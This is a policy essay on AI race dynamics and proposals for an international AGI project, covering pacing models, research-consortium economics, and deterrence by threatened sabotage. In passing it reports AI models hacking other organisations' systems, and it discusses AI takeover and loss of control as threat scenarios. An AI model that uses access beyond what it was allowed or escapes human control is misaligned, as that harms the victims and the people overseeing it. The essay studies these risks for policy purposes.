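Each company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate, β. If both advance at full speed, their profits grow at rate α − β. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

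#### The value of pacing

The simplest case is one in which λ is the same everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both companies start level with each other and with safety. Per unit of current profit, the two possible futures are worth:

- **Both pace forever:** 1/(r − g(α − β)). There is never a disaster, but profits grow only at the rate g(α − β).
- **Both race forever:** 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a disaster may end them, which reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate.

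Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the companies give up by pacing.

For example, let r = 0.3 and α − β = 0.2. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), the cutoff is 0.10. If g = 0.8, it is 0.04, because pacing reduces growth by less. If these are annual rates, a λ of 0.10 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year, and 0.04 means about 3.9%.

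This calculation shows which future the companies would prefer if they could choose it together, but not that each would act that way on its own, because each also has to consider how its rival will respond.

#### When each company would pace

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, companies that are level race up to the threshold and then stay on it. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the company ahead decides when to slow down and let it catch up.

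A strategy is an equilibrium here if neither company can gain by departing from it, at any combination of capabilities and safety. There are three possibilities:

- **Only racing:** If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both companies pacing forever from a level start on the threshold. Either company could race and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival did.
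- **Racing or pacing:** If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both strategies are equilibria. Each company would be better off if both paced, but it can't bring that about just by slowing down itself.
- **Only pacing:** If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is great enough that a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

The upper cutoff is higher because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way, it loses growth from its own capability, but it benefits from its rival's slower progress only if the rival slows down too.

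If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which fits the example above, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.10 | λ from 0.10 to 0.15 | λ above 0.15 |
| 0.8 | λ below 0.04 | λ from 0.04 to 0.06 | λ above 0.06 |

When the danger rises with distance from the threshold, the same theorem holds with λ replaced by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising danger. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all favour pacing.

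#### What the leader does with its lead

In the middle range, whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one company is on the threshold, slightly ahead of the other. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader slows down, and both remain safe from then on. If the follower will always race, a leader that slows down gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races.

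A leader far above the threshold may also race forever, even when its rival is following the pacing strategy. Pausing would mean slower growth and continuing danger during the long wait for safety to catch up. A project that plans to race ahead and pause later may therefore find stopping less attractive once it has a long lead than it did at the start.

#### Hidden capabilities

Companies often know more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, rivals can't see it and it produces no profit or danger. A company that secretly starts racing can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices.

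Lasting pacing is impossible at low risk, however short the delay, and possible at any delay once risk is above the upper cutoff. In the middle range, it is possible only if the delay is below some limit. With g = 0.5 and the other numbers above, the formula gives a limit of about six months when λ is 0.105 and about two and a half years when λ is 0.12. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

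Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They give the example of outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models.

#### Applying the model to an international project

The paper's results suggest two ways an international project could help, though the paper doesn't discuss such projects. If pooling researchers sped up safety work enough to raise g from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would become worthwhile at a much lower level of danger. A project could also open its unreleased models to inspection, which would reassure the rival that it was not secretly racing. The rival would have to accept similar inspections to reassure the project.

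In the model, a project could also make matters worse. Its larger training runs might raise the maximum speed of development from 1 to 1.2 on both sides, perhaps because rivals copied its methods. If safety progress stayed at 0.5, the lower cutoff would then rise from 0.10 to 0.14, and a danger of 0.12 a year, which could have supported pacing before, would be too low.

Governments might be more cautious than the companies in the model, which consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also considered the harm to society. But the model assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, and the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland shows that this assumption is far from true.

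### Whether governments would spend the lead

The United States already has a lead, and its government does not want to use it to slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the country must stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

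Anthropic expects a longer lead to change such attitudes. It argues that when competitors are closely matched, companies feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so he wants them to make that lead as large as possible.

The researcher Zilan Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough for the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be. Several said that tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but no one could say when the gap would be wide enough.

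Qian argues that fear of China depends only partly on how good its models are. People also point to its engineers, data and electricity supply, although electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. If Qian is right, a project could double its lead and still find reasons not to use it to slow down.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations' systems. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. These pauses show that leading developers are willing to give up some time after a visible incident, but an international project would also need to pause for dangers that had not yet caused one.

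Some caution would barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at nine to one and also considers the lead large enough to allow a slowdown. On the Institute for Progress's figures, even giving up half of all computing power would shorten the lead by only about three months. If so, the United States could slow down modestly without a pooled project but lacks the willingness to do it.

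An international project could agree in advance on when it will pause and what must happen before it resumes. Existing treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends limiting AI for a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. He also suggests that a country with a longer lead could accept conditions that track the danger more closely, even if they are harder to verify.

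The United States would control most decisions under Forethought's plan, so its partners could not count on it to pause voluntarily. Their best opportunity to secure a pause would be the project's responsible scaling policy, which needs more votes than the United States would have. They would have to negotiate firm rules for pausing before they committed their money and chips, while the United States still needed their agreement.

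## Whether sharing costs and results speeds up development

A joint project can speed up AI development even after its members have stopped competing with each other. It can raise more money than any member would spend alone, keep researchers from repeating each other's work, and give every member the results. Governments that set up a project to relieve the pressure to hurry might therefore reach AGI sooner than they would have as rivals.

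### Raising more money

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan would deliberately speed up development. MacAskill acknowledges in the proposal that training runs three or ten times larger "would accelerate AI development". The speedup would be about five months for runs three times larger and about 11 months for runs ten times larger, using the previous section's rough conversion.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their estimates imply that a model scoring 50% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning would have scored about 59% with three times as much training computation and 69% with ten times as much. For the larger models from major developers, the same increases would have raised the score to only about 56% and 61%.

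Sharing costs would cover only part of the increase. If the United States paid in proportion to its 52% share, the total budget would be less than twice the American contribution. A run ten times larger would therefore still cost the United States at least five times the full cost of the smaller run.

Governments can also remove obstacles that companies can't. MacAskill suggests that they promise to buy very large numbers of chips later, which would reduce uncertainty for the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. They could also commission power plants and waive environmental or planning rules for data centres. If the project later broke up, competing developers could use this extra capacity to race.

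How much governments would pay depends on what they expect AI to do. If American leaders expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, MacAskill thinks cost-sharing would be one of the project's main attractions. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, they would accept much larger costs. He thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that governments are more likely to create a project if they hold the second. A project might therefore speed up development most when leaders already believe that dangerous systems are close.

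### Why MacAskill accepts earlier AGI

In a footnote to Forethought's proposal, MacAskill explains why he would accept earlier AGI in exchange for the ability to pause. He expects much more labour to go into safety once AI systems can work as researchers, so he values time after that point more than time before it. These systems might not have exactly the goals their developers intended, but he thinks people could still control or pay them if they were only about as capable as humans.

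Suppose AI systems can do ten times as much safety work in a month as people do now. A project that gets these systems 11 months early loses 11 months of safety work at today's pace, but if it then pauses development for 11 months, the systems can do ten times as much work as it lost.

This argument works only for tasks that AI can take over. An earlier AGI would give legislatures and treaty negotiators less time to prepare, and automated researchers might not be able to make up for that. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill himself expects human intellectual abilities to speed up much less than AI. The argument also fails if the project gets its automated researchers early and then does not pause.

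### A model of joint research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a standard economic model of research cooperation between competitors. Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses an amount of research, x, which lowers its production costs, and then decides how much to produce.

Part of each firm's research also helps its competitor, which doesn't pay for it. The spillover, β, is the share that helps the competitor, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If firms 1 and 2 do x₁ and x₂ of research, firm 1's cost of producing one unit falls by x₁ + βx₂.

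Research becomes more expensive the more of it a firm does: an amount x costs γx²/2. The product sells at a price of a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity, and each unit costs A to produce before any research. Each firm then does the following amount of research:

- **Separate research:** x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- **Joint research:** x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Under joint research, the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers. They do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below. For example, if a − A = 1 and bγ = 2, cooperation reduces each firm's research from 0.26 to 0.16 when β is 0.2, and raises it from 0.18 to 0.31 when β is 0.8.

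The dividing line is a spillover rate of one half because a firm's research takes customers from its competitor but also lowers the competitor's costs through the spillover. The net effect on the competitor's output is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the spillover rate, so it is negative below one half and positive above it. Partners take this effect into account and separate firms don't, so partners do less research than separate firms when the effect is negative and more when it is positive.

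The low-spillover case resembles racing. Amir, Garcia and colleagues describe it as a prisoner's dilemma in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*. Both firms would be better off if both did less research, but neither wants to cut back alone. They consider the extra research good for consumers and society, because in such models faster progress only makes products cheaper.

### Sharing results as well as decisions

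The comparison above keeps β the same whether or not the firms cooperate, but a joint project would usually raise it. In a 1990 erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that β could reach 1 among partners, for example if they integrate their laboratories.

The table applies their formulas to the example above. "Progress" is the total fall in each firm's unit cost, from its own research and from what it receives from the other firm. β is the spillover before any agreement to share.

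| Arrangement | Progress if β = 0.2 | Progress if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Joint decision on research, no extra sharing | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Full sharing, but each firm decides its own research | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Full sharing and a joint decision on research | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full sharing, joint research and joint sales | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sharing everything without agreeing on spending slows progress, because each firm can rely on the other's research. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) reaches the same conclusion in a related model. An AI project that depended on voluntary national contributions could have this problem. Forethought's plan reduces this risk by tying each member's profits and votes to its investment.

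Partners that share everything and decide together how much research to do make more progress than separate firms, whatever the initial level of spillover. The one-half rule is therefore relevant to governments that coordinate their spending but keep separate AI programmes. A project that builds one system for all its members could speed up development at any initial level of spillover.

Joint sales speed up development further, because firms that don't compete on price keep more of the gains from their research. Intelsat for AGI comes closest to this arrangement, since its members would develop AI together and divide the profits.

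### What research consortia have done in practice

The best-known test is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987–88. The US government agreed to pay half of its planned annual budget of $200 million. Irwin and Klenow, in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimate that members cut their overall research spending by about $300 million a year, which they attribute to less duplicated work.

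Firms that share research can spend less without slowing progress. If 14 firms replace 14 identical $1 million projects with one shared project, they save $13 million and learn just as much.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang describe the estimated cut in research as only marginally statistically significant. They also doubt the explanation for it, because low spillovers might have led partners to cut research too, as in the model above. They add that savings can pay for new work. In their example, two companies must each complete the same preliminary projects before developing their own products. If they split the cost of those projects, both may develop products that neither could have afforded alone. In AI, a shared data centre or basic model could make a member's own programme affordable in the same way, and this might also make breakout easier.

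Japanese consortia give broader evidence. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara examined government-sponsored consortia from 1980 to 1992, with usable data on about 145. They counted members' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after each project. Consortia performed better when members had more to learn from each other, and best when they focused on basic research. They performed somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers, though the evidence for this was weaker.

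*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participation in consortia increased firms' research spending and research productivity. Sakakibara offers one reason in a separate model, in which more knowledge spills over between members from different industries and they work harder to learn from it.

The Japanese consortia often brought together firms that were not direct competitors. A project that merged the leading AI companies would combine direct competitors, so the Japanese results may overstate how much it would speed up research.

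### What carries over to AI

Like chipmakers, governments and AI companies could have an incentive to rely on their partners' research, and to invest more when they keep more of the gains. But d'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledge that their model leaves out many crucial features of research, and some of these omissions matter more for AI than for ordinary products.

The model has no disasters, so the best level of research for society is always higher than the level the firms choose. Danger could reverse the effect of cooperation. In the high-spillover example (β = 0.8, b = 1 and γ = 2), suppose that each unit of research by either firm causes some expected damage to both. If the damage to each firm is 0.1 per unit, separate firms do 0.11 units of research each and partners do 0.16 each. If it is 0.2, separate firms do 0.04 each, but partners do none because they count the damage to both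 firms.

Cooperation speeds up research when members see little danger and slows it down when they see a lot. A joint project could bring AGI much closer while its members are still unconcerned, even if it would later be more cautious than competing developers.

The model also has no special prize for finishing first. Its firms earn more whenever research lowers their costs, so they have a reason to keep developing even without a rival. In the Armstrong model, a merger removes the prize for finishing first, and with it the reason to hurry. AI developers have both motives, and a merger would remove only the motive to finish first.

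The analysis also leaves out states. A government may welcome an ally's progress even if its own companies lose some sales, or fear a rival's progress even if it makes useful products cheaper. These preferences could move the dividing line away from one half.

Finally, the model includes no firms outside the project. Flamm and Wang cite some evidence that firms outside SEMATECH benefited from its technical announcements. A project run by a bloc of states could similarly speed up AI development in a rival state that learned from its results.

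Followers may have little reason to join a joint project if they can learn a lot from leaders without joining. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* (Atallah, 2005) finds that firms share results and make research decisions together when spillovers, the knowledge each gains from the other's research, are similar in both directions, but keep competing when spillovers are moderately unequal. Unequal spillovers could discourage cooperation in AI, where followers can train on the outputs of leaders' models.

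### How fast AI methods spread

Available figures don't measure β for AI directly, but they show where progress comes from and how quickly competitors catch up.

Mertens and colleagues find that computing power explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models in their data. This suggests low spillovers at the frontier, because competitors can't copy a data centre as they can a method. They also find lasting differences in how efficiently companies use computing power, and conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

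Methods do spread, however. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. They exclude reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, and use outside estimates for some proprietary models.

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag the leaders by four months on average, which suggests that much of the leaders' progress soon reaches others. Models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis find that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation. *How far behind are open models?* cautions that the gap in real work is probably larger than tests show, because large companies have more varied data and more feedback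 from customers.

The answer depends partly on which time period matters. Competitors can reproduce most of what a leader achieves within a few years, which points to a β above one half, but much less within a few months. In the Institute for Progress estimates from the previous section, distillation cuts a 13-month Chinese lag roughly in half, which suggests a β close to one half.

Governments that coordinated their purchases of computing power but kept separate AI models would probably be below one half, because one member's chips do little for another member's AI models. In the model, such an agreement would slow development. A single shared project would speed it up unless its members took the danger seriously enough to hold back.

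### Choosing what to speed up

Supporters can reply that a project need not speed up every kind of AI. MacAskill proposes "differential AI development", limiting the most dangerous capabilities while promoting those that help people manage the risks. He is most worried about AI that can automate AI research, because it could make gradual progress so rapid that people have little time to respond.

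Under this proposal, the project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a computing threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other frontier models.

MacAskill suggests two ways to enforce the limit. Governments could require companies to get permission for every run above the threshold, as the draft treaty would require of its members, or they could allow large runs without permission but make it illegal to produce a model with the forbidden abilities. The second option is less restrictive but riskier.

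Only a few companies could afford very large training runs, so the project could inspect them closely. It could test models at regular intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. MacAskill compares the rule to financial fraud law, which governments enforce even though they can't list every form of fraud in advance.

He wants to promote capabilities such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding mutually beneficial agreements, and rapid education. Governments could support them with grants and prizes, promise to buy systems that reach a certain standard, or build them within the project.

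MacAskill expects this approach to reduce racing because countries outside the project would have access to many advanced AI systems and less reason to build their own. He also thinks rivals could benefit from each other's progress in some areas. For example, the United States and a competitor would both benefit from an AI system that helped them find acceptable treaty terms.

### Whether the capabilities can be separated

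According to the introduction to Forethought's series, MacAskill is uncertain whether the plan is technically feasible. The two main difficulties he identifies are covering every sufficiently dangerous capability and preventing others from using further training to add forbidden abilities to a permitted model. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can "meaningfully" automate AI research.

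Some evidence suggests that developers can improve particular skills separately. Computer programs play chess and Go far better than people but lack other advanced abilities. Mertens and colleagues found that models differed much more in efficiency on a mathematics test than on their broad test, and suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity and four months behind overall, although it measured the two gaps at different times.

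But the large role of computing power suggests the opposite. If most frontier progress comes from larger training runs, a run meant to improve forecasting or policy advice could also improve the reasoning that AI research requires. The overlap is even greater in programming. A model that writes and tests software well has many of the skills of a machine-learning engineer, and companies would be reluctant to give up such a useful product.

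Protective uses of AI can also be dangerous. Defenders need AI that can analyze software flaws, but attackers can use the same ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

As methods improve, the computing threshold would gradually become less effective. If shared improvements again had the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in computing power, a developer could match a model trained with 10^27 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^26. A fixed threshold would then miss the developer's model, even if it could automate AI research. The project could lower the threshold, but that would bring more companies under inspection and make close supervision harder.

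Differential development would also restrain outside companies more than the project itself. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would still build superintelligence eventually, so its members would have to decide when to develop the research-automating AI that they forbid to others. The project could delay developing it while working on protective systems. But if large training runs improved both protective and research-automating abilities, funding runs ten times larger for protective purposes would also bring automated AI research closer.

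## How an excluded great power responds

A project run by a bloc of countries, with very large training runs and control over chip supplies, might gain a lead long enough for careful safety work. But the leading power outside the bloc, most likely China, would see a group of governments pooling their resources to reach AGI first, and could not be sure whether they would use their lead to make AI safer or to dominate other countries. If it feared domination, it could speed up its own programme, steal the project's results or attack the project.

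Any of these responses could increase racing. An outsider that is short of chips may cut safety work to save time. Theft and sabotage could erase the lead that the members meant to use for safety work.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

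The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence increased military power in a sudden leap and overcame nuclear deterrence, which *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls "a high bar". Rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. A nuclear-armed state that expected the project to meet both conditions would see it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. The state could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the United States would not risk nuclear war in response.

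The same assumptions make two other dangers worse. A sudden leap leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. Even if the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow democracy at home. An international project offers some protection against such a takeover because its members can check one another, but it does less to reduce the risk of war.

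Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not yet realise what superintelligence could do.
- It can hide how close it is to succeeding.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning that they would rather not risk an attack.

Each of the three conditions would be difficult for a bloc project to meet. A public treaty to build AGI would show rivals how much the members expect from it, and rivals could monitor the members' data centres, electricity use and supply chains. The last condition requires a close race, but the members pool their resources to gain a lead. A longer lead therefore gives members more time for safety work and the outsider a stronger reason to attack.

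Security creates a similar problem. If the outsider can steal the project's research, the members lose much of their lead. If it can't, it may see force as its only option.

The evidence that a rival would attack is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly used military force, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. The game is more useful for suggesting a motive. Its designers expect the state that is behind to feel justified in attacking if no treaty already guarantees other countries' autonomy after the leader deploys its AI.

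### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who consider a race inevitable often think of it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents this view with the payoffs below, where State A's payoff comes first in each cell. The ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
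| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is really a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
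| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because a state that races alone risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If B races, A still does better by racing. The two states could end up both holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Neither state needs to be certain that the other will hold back. Let p be the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better by holding back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold falls as the gains from mutual restraint rise. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough.

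Once the members of a bloc project start work, an excluded power has good reason to think that they are racing, even if they consider their project cautious. This changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, because the excluded power would have raced anyway. But in a trust dilemma, it might have held back if it had been confident that the members would too, so the project could start a race that neither side wanted.

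#### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first kind of game to the second by changing one payoff at a time:

1. **Both race: from 2 to 1.** They list five catastrophic risks: AI takeover, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly solve only the first.
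2. **One races alone: from 4 to 3.** The winner may not gain a decisive advantage. AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival can use theft or sabotage to stay close.
3. **Both hold back: from 3 to 5.** The states can work together on safety, and cooperation may also make war less likely.

The argument depends mostly on the last step. After the first two steps, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, and it does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice. Only the extra value of cooperation gives a state a reason to hold back, and even then it must think its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same.

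If a bloc project denies the excluded power a share in safety research, inspections and benefits, it removes much of the extra value that makes restraint worthwhile. Sharing them could preserve some of that value.

Leaders' estimates of the risks matter as much as the structure of the game. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States will build. But if building also brings a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk rises to about 24%, and holding back becomes the better choice.

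#### What inspections could prove

Arms control often fails because inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect that balance to be easier to strike for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a project would need enormous data centres that rivals could identify, and the economy would not yet depend on a system that nobody had built. They recognise that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

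Inspections could show an outsider that a bloc project is keeping to agreed limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision. They can't convince the outsider that the project does not exist, so they would be less reassuring than mutual restraint, but they would give the outsider some reason not to assume the worst.

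### Threatening to sabotage the project

A great power excluded from an AI project has less need to race it if it can stop the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give one of them dominance. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals would make such threats because a state that builds superintelligence could undermine their security if it keeps control of it, or endanger everyone if it loses control.

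*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how states could use the threat of sabotage to deter each other's AI projects, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, above all fully autonomous AI research, and would respond to violations with gradually more severe sabotage. They would also agree on inspections. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM would not depend on retaliation, because a state would act before its rival's project succeeded. The threat could work even if nobody knew who had carried out the sabotage.

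Critics doubt that such threats would be credible or effective:

- **Willingness to attack:** Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis question whether governments would see the danger clearly enough to consider aggressive action. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.
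- **Cost to the target:** Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might therefore decide to keep going and hope that the attack fails.
- **Warning time:** Abecassis argues that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.
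- **Means of attack:** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a well-defended project might resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving its rivals to choose between missiles and doing nothing. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better methods and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman's objection by saying that threats can be useful even if the project continues. Members would have to spend money on defence instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. This claim is weaker than saying that sabotage would prevent superintelligence, but it still supports the view that an outsider could slow a bloc project without speeding up its own.

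A bloc project would complicate such a standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation, whereas Forethought's plan calls for security strong enough to stop theft by states. The two aims are partly compatible. Members could encrypt the trained models to make them hard to steal, but leave the data centres above ground, where a rival could still disable them.

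The plan would also place half of the project's computing power on the territory of the other founding members. A rival could threaten those data centres without attacking the United States, and the eight partners would face this danger in return for a combined 15% of the shares. The threat might put some of them off joining, or it could draw more countries into a war.

An outsider could also target chip supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Taiwan makes a large share of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war.

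### Why exclusion might change little

The argument so far assumes that the outsider would race less if the bloc did not exist, but it may already be racing as fast as it can. If China already uses every advanced chip it can get, a bloc project can't make it go much faster, because fear alone would not close the American lead in computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

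The evidence suggests that China could still do more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that developers published many of their best models. They think none of this would be likely in a real race between states. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

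This evidence comes mostly from public behaviour, and a secret programme would not show up in it. A government that has not yet spent heavily, restricted its researchers or stopped its companies from publishing models could do all three in response to a bloc. Even if it couldn't get more chips, it could move the ones it has from commercial services to frontier training.

#### Whether a large lead discourages rivals

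A bloc might get so far ahead that its rival stops trying to catch up. Race models offer some support for this, since Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. But a rival that gives up the race might not accept defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

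Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. A bloc that planned to slow down once it was far ahead would also face a dangerous period before it got there.

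The outsider's response to a large lead depends largely on what it expects to happen if it loses. It may give up if it expects to be poorer than its rivals but still independent, but it has little to lose by resisting if it expects the winner to overthrow its government.

#### Whether a coalition looks less threatening

An outsider might fear a coalition less than the United States acting alone. Forethought argues that coalitions are less likely to become authoritarian, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks and balances. One example in its draft treaty is a rule to prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country. A coalition also leaves fewer countries outside. Forethought suggests that some states could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war if the United States built AGI alone, and those that became members would have less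 reason to do so.

China might not find these arguments convincing. The founding members would be the United States and countries closely aligned with it, and the United States would hold more than half the votes. Some supporters of a democratic coalition also describe its purpose in military terms. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's 2024 call for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

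A coalition may also be able to withhold more from an outsider than a single country could, since Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers might still sell to China if the United States acted alone. From China's point of view, the partners might restrain how the United States uses AI but also help it cut off Chinese developers.

### Paying outsiders to stop

Forethought's plan tries to make losing the race acceptable. A country that doesn't join can still be "in good standing" if inspectors can verify that it has not tried to train models above the project's computing threshold without permission, and if it has not attacked members. The plan treats the three groups of countries as follows:

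| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | In proportion to investment | A share of a reserved 10% | None |
| Influence over decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier chips | May buy them | No right to buy them | No right to buy them |
| Access to AI models and trade in AI products | Yes | Yes, with restricted model access | No |
| Promise not to use AI against their sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |

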